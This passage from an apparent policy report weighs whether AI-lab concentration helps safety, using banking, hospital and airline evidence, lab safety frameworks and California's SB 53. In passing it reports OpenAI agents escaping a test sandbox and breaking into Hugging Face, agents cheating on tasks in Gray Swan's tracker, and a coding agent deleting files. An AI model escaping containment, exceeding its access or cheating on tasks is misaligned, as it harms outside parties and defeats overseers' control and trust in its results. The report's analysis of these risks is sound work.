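|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% more | – |
| 5 | 53% more | 17% less |
| 10 | 100% more | 33% less |

Ten firms spend too much on safety from the industry's point of view, yet each of their products is less safe than it would be if there were only two firms.

The provider may invest too little in safety training, because its training helps every firm but it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If it has half of the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5, it does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximise industry profit. The firms would all gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they bargain separately, and only after the provider has paid for its training.

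In that example, the firms make up the difference with their own training, so their products are just as safe, but making them safe costs more. The provider affects the final level of safety only when it does so much training that the firms add none.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers smaller errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. It also offers little insight into competition among labs. In an extension with several providers, competition lowers their fees without changing safety investment, but this assumes that accidents don't damage a provider's reputation. If they do, a lab can win customers from a rival by being safer, which is the main way competition among labs could make products safer.

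### Which customers ask for safety?

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that demand for safety depends on whom the labs sell to. It draws on dozens of interviews with people in industry, government and research, but doesn't estimate how much more any group of customers would pay for safety.

Established businesses are usually cautious. A power company, for example, could face lawsuits and lasting damage to its reputation if an AI system disrupted its service. CNAS suggests that labs competing for such customers could start a "race to the top" in reliability. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses. OpenAI relies more on consumers, but it expects businesses to provide about 40 percent of its revenue by 2030.

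However, businesses find it hard to tell which models are safe. Labs publish model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, but the cards follow no common standard and are written mainly for developers. Outside evaluators such as METR write mostly for researchers. Suppose a safe model is worth $100 to a buyer and an unsafe one $60, and that making a model safe costs the lab $20. Buyers who could tell the difference would pay up to $40 more for the safe model. If they can't, and think the two are equally common, they would pay up to $80 for either. A lab that skips the safety work then gets the same price and saves $20.

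Consumers are likely to demand less. They may worry about losing their own data, but they have little reason to pay for protection against attacks on other people. Experience with earlier online products suggests that few consumers study how a company handles their data.

Governments care more than other customers about harm to the public, and they can require safety in their contracts. But they may also want fewer safeguards. CNAS gives the example of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military and law enforcement uses.

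When a lab uses a model only internally, no outside customer can demand that it be safer. The lab may spend less on safeguards because it doesn't expect to release the model, even though the model could leak. On the other hand, fewer people can misuse it.

Customers' demand for reliability will therefore do most to prevent failures that disrupt their own work. It may also reduce some wider dangers, since an agent that follows its owner's instructions is probably less likely to attack someone else. But a bank has almost no commercial reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

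### Can liability fill the gap?

Liability makes a company pay for harm to strangers, which gives it a financial reason to prevent that harm. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. A lab that would have to pay for all of it should be willing to spend up to $100 million to remove the danger. But a lab worth only $2 billion would go bankrupt before paying the full amount, so the danger costs its owners only $20 million on average. A larger lab has more to lose, which is one advantage of concentration, but the damage from a true catastrophe could exceed the value of any company.

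In Tsoy's model, safety investment doesn't depend on how the law divides an existing liability between the provider and the firms that use its AI model, because a provider that has to pay more charges higher fees. Adding new liability usually increases safety investment if training can prevent the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable and may reduce investment.

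American courts haven't yet settled how to divide responsibility among labs, companies that build applications and users. CNAS notes that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, probably doesn't protect companies whose AI writes the material itself. Some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they can't measure the risk. In a working insurance market, safer labs could pay lower premiums, but insurers, like customers, need to know which labs are safer.

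### What would a monopolist do?

A monopolist has more to lose from an accident because the value of its expected future profits, which economists call franchise value, is higher. For example, a lab might earn $100 million a year and be worth $1 billion. Skipping some tests would earn it an extra $40 million this year but create a 5 percent chance of an accident that destroys the business. That risk costs its owners $50 million on average, so they do better by testing. If competition halved the lab's profits and value, the risk would cost them only $25 million, and they would do better by skipping the tests.

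A monopolist also has no rival to beat to a release, and more money to spend on safety. CNAS cites reports that safeguards take up 5 to 16 percent of the cost of inference at leading labs. If inference costs 60 cents per dollar of revenue, as it probably did at Anthropic in 2025, safeguards cost between 3 and 10 cents. If inference costs 15 cents, they cost about 1 to 2 cents. Either amount is hard to afford for a firm that barely breaks even and easy for one with high margins, though high margins don't give a monopolist a reason to spend the money on safety.

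A monopolist's customers may not give it a reason to make its products safer either. Users harmed by a lab's product can switch if the lab has competitors, but a monopolist loses only those who would rather have no product at all.

*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), by the economist Michael Spence, identifies a further problem. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price chooses quality to suit the marginal buyer, the one who is almost ready to stop buying. Other customers may care much more about quality, but they will buy anyway.

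For example, suppose an AI system is worth $100,000 to each of 100 hospitals and $50,000 to each of 300 shops. A monopolist earns the most by charging $50,000 and selling to all of them. A new safety feature would cost $5,000 per customer and be worth $20,000 to a hospital but only $2,000 to a shop. The feature's average value is $6,500 per customer, which is more than it costs. But the monopolist can't raise the price by more than $2,000 without losing the shops, so it leaves the feature out. With competition, another lab could sell a safer version to the hospitals.

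Spence's argument doesn't imply that a monopolist always provides too little safety, because the marginal buyers may be the most cautious ones. Many businesses limit their use of AI because their lawyers or security staff worry about it. A monopolist that wanted to win them over might make its product safer than its existing customers would choose.

Expecting a government rescue could also cancel the safety benefit of having more to lose. CNAS warns that a monopolist in powerful AI would be "too big to fail" because society would depend on it so heavily. If the owners of the $1 billion lab expected the government to save their investment in 60 percent of cases, their expected loss from the 5 percent risk would fall from $50 million to $20 million, and they would skip the tests even without a competitor.

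### Banks with something to lose

Banking provides the most direct evidence about franchise value. Deposit insurance protects most customers if a bank fails, so they have little reason to avoid risky banks. Until the 1970s, American laws protected many banks from competition by restricting where they could open branches. States then relaxed these rules, and money market funds began competing for savings. In the 1980s, an average of almost 100 American banks failed each year, the highest rate in fifty years.

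*Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (Keeley, 1988) proposed that competition had reduced banks' franchise value, and that banks responded by making riskier investments and holding less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. According to *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz), the version published in 1990 found that banking reforms, the fall in franchise value and the rise in bank failures were directly related.

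Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, studied more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. They estimated franchise value from the gap between a company's market value and the cost of replacing its assets, and measured risk by how much its share price moved from week to week. After adjusting for company size and local economic growth, they found that a bank with a franchise value equal to 5 percent of its assets was about 18 percent less risky than a similar bank with none. The safer banks held more capital and spread their lending more widely, but they didn't do less business lending, which is relatively risky.

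This is good evidence that firms with valuable futures take more care, but weaker evidence that monopoly makes firms safer. A bank can also have a high franchise value because it is well run or knows its borrowers well, and by the period of this study these factors had become more important sources of franchise value than protection from competition.

Demsetz and colleagues also looked for signs that banks expected a rescue. Governments are more likely to help when many banks get into trouble together, so a valuable bank might worry less about risks it shares with others than about its own. But franchise value reduced both kinds of risk by similar amounts. That is mildly reassuring, although the banks may have found shared risks easier to reduce.

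A theoretical paper by Hellmann and colleagues (2000) explains why forcing banks to hold more capital may not be enough to stop them from gambling. More capital discourages gambling by putting more of the owners' money at stake. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces the bank's franchise value, the future profits it would lose by failing. A bank that plans to gamble can also offer savers slightly higher interest and take deposits from more careful banks. Hellmann and colleagues recommend combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates, which would prevent this bidding and keep banks profitable. A rule that made AI labs hold large reserves against accidents could likewise put more of their owners' money at stake while reducing the future profits they have to protect.

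*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) challenges this line of argument. It describes the evidence as "mixed" and shows that concentration can make banks riskier, because a bank with few competitors charges more for loans and its borrowers respond by taking bigger risks.

Suppose a borrower can put a $100 loan into a project that is certain to earn $15, or into a gamble with an even chance of earning $24 or ending in default. At 5 percent interest, the certain project leaves the borrower $10 and the gamble leaves $9.50 on average. At 9 percent, the figures are $6 and $7.50, so the borrower gambles and the bank may lose its money. A monopolist's high prices could similarly make AI less safe by driving customers to cheaper models with weaker safeguards.

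### When customers want less safety

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. The driver pays for the test and wants the car to pass, but other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which supports the idea that the threat of switching made them lenient. The state limited the price of a test, so garages had less room to compete on price and more reason to attract drivers with an easy pass.

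This closely resembles some uses of AI. A model that refuses dangerous requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones, such as a security researcher's question about a computer virus. The researcher may then switch to a more permissive model. If enough customers do the same, labs will face pressure to weaken their safeguards, even if every lab would prefer to keep them. Customers would find it harder to put that pressure on a monopolist.

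### Hospitals and airlines

Competition between hospitals has often saved lives. In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, Kessler and McClellan (2000) studied elderly American heart attack patients covered by Medicare, a public insurance programme that pays hospitals set rates. They predicted each hospital's market from factors such as distance, so that patients choosing better hospitals would not distort the results. In 1991, patients in the most concentrated markets were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the least concentrated.

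England is a useful comparison because it has tried two kinds of hospital competition. In 2006, the National Health Service (NHS) began letting patients choose their hospital, while the government fixed prices. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many potential rivals with those that had few, before and after the reform. A 10 percent lower HHI, a measure of market concentration, went with a fall of about 3 percent in the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack, without higher spending. Few people choose a hospital during a heart attack, so researchers use these deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality.

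In the 1990s, by contrast, English hospitals had competed for contracts with public buyers, who could negotiate prices. The buyers could see waiting times, but the government didn't publish death rates, so hospitals shortened waits at the expense of the quality of care. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that competition reduced waiting times and increased deaths from heart attacks.

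Airline passengers can't inspect an engine, but crashes are public and investigators usually find the cause. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. This fits the idea that firms need money and something to lose if they are to keep their products safe. But the United States let airlines compete freely on fares and routes from 1978, and accident rates continued to fall. Regulators still set minimum safety standards, so airlines could compete on price but could not abandon maintenance.

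### Which of these cases resemble AI?

The table compares the cases that tell us most about competition itself.

| | Who bears the harm? | What can buyers judge? | Prices | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients | Some measures of quality | Fixed | Fewer deaths |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Patients | Waiting times, but not death rates | Negotiated | More deaths |
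| New York emissions tests | The public | Whether the car passes | Capped | More lenient tests |
| American banks | Owners, the deposit insurer and taxpayers | Insured savers have little reason to check | Limits on deposit rates removed by the mid-1980s | Probably more risk, but disputed |

When firms can't compete on price, they compete harder on whatever else buyers want. Hospital patients wanted better care, but garage customers wanted their cars to pass inspection easily, so fixing prices doesn't by itself make competition safe. When firms can set their own prices, they may cut any kind of quality that buyers can't see.

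For ordinary failures that harm customers, the AI market currently looks most like the English hospital market of the 1990s. Labs set their own prices, and buyers can compare cost and speed much more easily than the chance of a rare but serious mistake. Competition could work more as it did after 2006 if buyers had independent safety results they could understand. Buyers can already see some failures easily. For example, a company whose coding agent keeps deleting files will soon notice and can change suppliers.

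Misuse is more like the emissions tests, because the people harmed are usually not the customers. Better information wouldn't solve this, since a customer who wants fewer refusals could use it to find the most permissive lab. But the airline comparison suggests that firms can compete intensely without becoming more dangerous if a regulator holds them all to the same minimum standard.

Catastrophic loss of control is the hardest AI risk to compare with these industries. Banking is the closest, because bank owners can take the profits from a gamble and leave much of the loss to others. But hundreds of banks have failed, so researchers could study the failures, and the surviving banks and their regulators could learn from them. Reputation can't discipline an AI lab in the same way if nobody can recover from the first serious accident.

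## How do AI labs treat safety when rivals are close?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trade-off between speed and safety, and most formal models of the race predict that labs with close rivals will take less care. There is less evidence of what labs do in practice. Some of the best evidence is in the labs' own safety policies, because three of these policies explain how a competitor's carelessness would affect the lab's precautions.

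### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, are mostly voluntary. They list the dangerous abilities a lab tests for and the precautions it takes when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The table compares a clause that OpenAI announced in April 2025 with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

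| | If a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may change its own requirements | It must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay "more protective" |
| Google | It may judge that releasing a similar model adds little risk | This applies to misuse, and rivals' models are one of several things it considers |
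| Anthropic | It doesn't promise to delay its own models | It keeps its basic protections whatever rivals do, and would "strongly consider" pausing |

Google reasons in terms of marginal risk, the extra danger from one more model. Suppose lab A releases a model without safeguards, which creates a 5 percent annual chance of a major attack. If lab B releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the chance rises only to 5.5 percent, because most attackers already use A's. But if A later fixes its model, attackers can switch to B's, and the chance falls only to 5 percent. Neither lab can now reduce the risk much by fixing its model alone, although the danger would disappear if both did. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival partly guards against this, but Google's clause has no equivalent minimum.

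Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for having contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then do at least as well. "Highly capable" roughly means meeting the threshold for dramatically accelerated AI progress, which Anthropic has told investors it may soon do.

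If several labs are close and one is careless, neither of Anthropic's promises applies. Suppose each rival has an 80 percent chance of being demonstrably careful, independently of the others. The chance that the second promise applies is then 80 percent with one rival, 64 percent with two and 41 percent with four. Anthropic's promises are therefore more likely to bind it when there are fewer labs.

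### How the promises changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it argued that if one lab paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In a statement to the press, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

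Anthropic weakened a central safety promise and gave its rivals as the reason, which is unusually direct evidence that competition changes how labs behave. But it also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a careless rival rather than responding to one. Competition is also a more flattering explanation than some others, such as finding the old promise too burdensome to keep.

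Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it made clear that it may pause even when its promises about competitors don't require it to. In July it clarified that AI progress has to speed up overall before it counts as dramatic acceleration. If AI doubled the pace of research but a chip shortage halved it, that would not count. The promises to delay depend on this threshold, so they will probably take effect later under the July revision.

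OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). It came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 (The Decoder). In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the clause may not survive.

Google, by contrast, tightened its safety rules in at least one way. The April 2026 version added "tracked capability levels", which bring some models into Google's risk process before they reach the most dangerous thresholds. Google and Anthropic were competing with the same labs, so competition did not push every lab's rules in the same direction.

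### OpenAI slows down

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). In July, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. Many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

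Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the critical threshold. This voluntary rule therefore seems to have slowed a lab with close rivals. It may not have been the only reason, because the break-in had also embarrassed OpenAI and exposed it to lawsuits and new regulation.

That same month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a "script flip", because Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public than OpenAI. By early September, Anthropic had temporarily changed its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the changes but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

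OpenAI and Anthropic were close competitors throughout. In July, the shares of Ramp's business customers paying each lab differed by only about four percentage points. This didn't stop OpenAI from slowing down or make the two labs act alike. OpenAI has since said that its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The harm wasn't obvious in the next month's sales, since spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's on OpenRouter in September. But the pause affected models that OpenAI had not yet released, so any loss of customers would come later.

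### What investors and employees hear

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, as METR's staff did, but it wants any further measures to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. The prospectus may understate that willingness because companies selling shares have a reason to reassure investors about costs. But it is consistent with Anthropic's safety policy, in which the strongest promises depend on what its rivals do.

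Anthropic's legal structure gives it some freedom to put safety ahead of profit. It is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to race, though the structure doesn't require it to slow down. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like an ordinary governance body than one focused on AI safety.

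Researchers and other employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

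OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. That delay is better evidence than a general promise, but its importance depends on how long it lasted. The employees' fears are also hard to weigh. The employees know far more than outsiders do, but they were anonymous, may not be typical of their colleagues, and were partly predicting what executives would do.

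### What do labs spend on safety?

The available figures on safety costs are scattered and measure different things. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and Constantin reports that the company won't pass this on to customers. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add 5 percent to the total cost. CNAS cited safeguards that account for 5 to 16 percent of inference costs, but those are for serving customers, while OpenAI's system covers its riskiest work, so the two figures can't be added.

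Delay is another drawback. Losing two weeks matters little to a lab that is six months ahead but could matter to one that is level with its rival. With the numbers in Gan's model of the race, a two-week delay would reduce a lab's chance of beating one equal rival from 50 to about 49 percent.

None of these figures gives a lab's total safety budget, safety headcount or usual testing time. We would need several years of that data to tell whether a lab cut back on safety when a competitor caught up.

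### Very different models in the same market

Some labs' models behave worse than others', which suggests that competition has not forced every lab down to the same low standard. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
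| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Elon Musk's AI company | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Companies in the same market evidently have a lot of freedom over how their models behave, or differ a lot in their ability to control that behaviour. But differences between companies can't fully explain the results, because the two Google models are 54.8 percentage points apart, while only 7.2 points separate Gemini 4 Neon from OpenAI's Astra. The tracker also measures only one kind of bad behaviour, so a model that rarely cheats could still help a criminal, and its maker could still be developing its next model recklessly.

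Several explanations besides competition could account for the differences in the table and in the labs' conduct:

- **Leadership.** Executives differ in how much risk they accept. This could explain lasting differences between labs, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between two models from the same company. It also can't easily explain why OpenAI slowed down in August and not earlier.
- **Company structure.** Anthropic's trust and founders' votes protect it from some pressure from shareholders. It still weakened its pause promise in February.
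- **Customers.** Businesses should care more than consumers about agents that cheat. But Anthropic, which relies more on businesses, had a cheating rate about five times OpenAI's, though both rates were low.
- **Technical skill.** Some labs may simply be better at training agents not to cheat. This fits the table well, and it might explain the gap at Google if the company applied newer methods to Neon than to Flash.
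- **Cash.** A lab with more money can better afford to wait. Anthropic's cash was almost twice the payments due under its contracts over the following year, so lack of money probably isn't why it is unwilling to slow down alone.

Competition may explain part of Google's gap. Flash, Google's line of faster, cheaper models, faces many low-priced open-weight rivals, so Google may have less reason to spend heavily on training it to behave well. But the gap would also appear if the older, smaller model were harder to train well.

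### Why the effect of concentration is hard to measure

Suppose we could measure each lab's safety effort every year. A simple statistical model would be

safety effort of lab i in year t = aᵢ + b × Cₜ + dₜ

where aᵢ covers lasting features of the lab, such as its leadership, and Cₜ is the concentration of the market. The last term, dₜ, covers everything else that changes for all labs in that year, such as more dangerous models or new laws. We want to know b, the effect of concentration.

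All the labs sell in the same worldwide market, so Cₜ is the same for each of them, and we can't estimate b by comparing labs within a year. Comparing different years doesn't isolate b either, because Cₜ and dₜ change together. Suppose labs cut safety from 8 to 6 percent of their computing while the HHI for business API spending rose from 2,770 to 4,067. The data would be the same whether concentration caused the whole fall or raised the safety share by 3 points while more efficient safety methods lowered it by 5.

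Researchers studying banks, hospitals and garages could compare dozens or thousands of firms that faced different amounts of competition. Frontier AI has only a handful of firms, and there is no second market with a different number of labs to compare them with.

It would be easier to study how a lab behaves when a rival gets close, because the gap between rivals varies between labs and from month to month. For example, a lab might normally test a model for 60 days but take only 40 when a competitor has just overtaken it. If the models were equally risky, the shorter testing would be good evidence of competitive pressure. Researchers would have to check that the lab hadn't responded to its rival with a minor update that needed less testing. The study would also measure only the effect of close rivals, and a merger that reduced three labs to two might still leave those two very close.

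This kind of study would need the dates when each lab finished training a model, started testing it and released it, including for models used only internally. It would also need comparable spending figures from the labs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs regularly disclose how they use their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In their hypothetical example, 64 percent goes to making models more capable, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to the classifiers that screen for misuse and 4 percent to other research, including safety. Regular reports would show whether the safety shares fell when a rival caught up. The labs would first have to agree on what counts as safety, since monitoring an agent for mistakes is both a safety measure and part of a good product.

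Researchers would also need to know how close the labs were. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic published the history of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training. OpenAI had published its own figures the month before, and Kaplan writes that labs rarely share this kind of data. Pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so two labs with similar losses could have models with very different abilities.

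## Does concentration make AI companies easier to regulate?

Regulatory leverage is a government's practical ability to learn what companies do and change it. A government can demand data about labs' safety work, while researchers have to rely on labs to volunteer it. If there are only three labs, a government can watch each one closely, but it may also depend more on each one.

### Fewer firms to watch

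METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to study how fast its research was going. At that pace, one team could study three labs in under eight months, but ten would take more than two years. Agreement is also easier to reach with fewer labs. The third column below assumes that each lab has a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposed rule, independently of the others.

| Equal labs | Time for one team to spend 11 weeks at each | Chance that every lab accepts the rule | Supply lost if the government closes one lab |
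|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 weeks | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 33 weeks | 73% | 33% |
| 10 | 110 weeks | 35% | 10% |

The last column is a reason to prefer more labs. A lab has less reason to fear closure when closing it would deprive its customers, including the government, of a third or all of their AI.

Large labs' computing sites are also easy to spot. According to the OECD, a megawatt of continuous power is roughly what 800 American homes use, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as 800,000 homes, which no lab could hide. But inspectors can't tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so they also need the lab's records.

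Big companies can also afford to comply with regulation. A $50 million safety audit would ruin most start-ups, but it would have cost Anthropic 0.3 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

When one company controls a model, the government can restrict access to it with a single order. When the Commerce Department wanted to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's two newest frontier models in June 2026, it only had to instruct Anthropic. A single order couldn't have cut them off from an open-weight model that 20 firms were running and anyone could download.

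### Laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to "large frontier developers". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly report to the state on the risks of models they use internally. Companies that exceed only the computing threshold have lighter duties.

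Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says, probably wrongly, that no existing model had reached 10²⁶ operations, which would mean that the law covered nobody. *SB 53 FAQs* names xAI and OpenAI as the only developers known to have passed both the computing threshold and the revenue threshold, which was then $100 million. The number of companies under the law is uncertain because outsiders often have to estimate how much computing a lab has used.

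The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test, so it can cover more companies, including smaller ones. Both laws will also cover more developers as training runs grow. If a developer behind the leaders increased its training compute 4.1-fold a year, the past rate for leading models, it would go from the EU threshold to California's in about 20 months.

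These laws may already have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

### Lobbying and capture

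Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* warns that concentration could make capture worse, even though it might also give developers more reason to take safety risks into account.

A small number of firms can organise against regulation more easily. Suppose a rule would cost the industry $900 million and a $100 million campaign would defeat it. If the industry consisted of three equal labs, each would save $300 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign itself. If there were 30 equal labs, each would save only $30 million, so a lab would have to persuade at least three others to share the cost, and each would prefer to let someone else pay.

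What lobbying achieves is easier to see in the text of a bill than in a company's lobbying budget. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that legislators made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". They include:

| | Earlier version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
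| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments for internal models | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Incidents that companies must report | Broader | Some types count only if they cause harm |

Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a single maximum penalty would barely affect it.

These changes are good evidence of industry influence, but weaker evidence that concentration caused it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and other associations opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The higher revenue threshold also helped smaller companies more than the leaders. Legislators had another reason to compromise, because the governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before.

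The pattern extends beyond California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice have become law. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024 and opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025 through several affiliated groups. Meta also wanted federal law to override state AI rules. One federal law would be simpler to follow, but companies would have only one legislature to persuade.

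KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53's narrower reporting rule did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED also says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this is debatable because the exclusion is for tests meant to make a model deceive its developer and get around its controls, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. Even without the exclusion, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

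### What a regulator can't check

Regulators get most of their information from the labs. Under California's SB 53, incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from public records requests, so outside experts can't check them. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies. That protects a company's identity if hundreds of firms send reports, but with only five to eight, readers may be able to guess which company an incident involved. If there were only one lab, anonymity would be impossible, and officials might have to leave out more detail to protect its secrets.

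When a lab has rivals, a regulator can compare it with them. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than OpenAI's Astra, which hardly ever cheated. If Google were the only lab, it could argue that nobody knew how to make an agent cheat less. Similarly, a lab can't easily argue that close monitoring is unaffordable when OpenAI already pays for it.

Such comparisons require every developer to report honestly. By late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED. The others may have had better controls, or may have had failures they didn't disclose. A regulator that rewarded the labs with the fewest reported incidents might encourage secrecy.

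Regulators also have trouble hiring staff, because the people who best understand frontier models can usually earn much more at a lab. If there are only three labs, an official who fines one of them may lose the chance of a job at a third of the leading employers. Governments could reduce this pressure by paying technical staff more or by limiting officials' moves to labs for a few years after they leave government, though such limits might also put off some applicants.

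### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic over military and law enforcement uses is a test of what a government can do when it has other suppliers. Suppose an agency gains $100 million a year from one lab's model, after paying for it, and would gain $85 million from a rival's. Dropping the first lab would cost the agency $15 million a year if it could switch to the rival, and $100 million if there were no rival.

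The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked these measures. She ruled that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

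A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain label, with one judge dissenting. In the court's view, the Pentagon doesn't have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The case was separate from Lin's and narrower, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026), so the ruling did not simply reverse Lin's decision. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was considering its options.

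The Pentagon could threaten to drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers, but Anthropic went to court instead of giving in. The company also had plenty of other customers. The Pentagon might have had more influence over a small lab that needed the contract.

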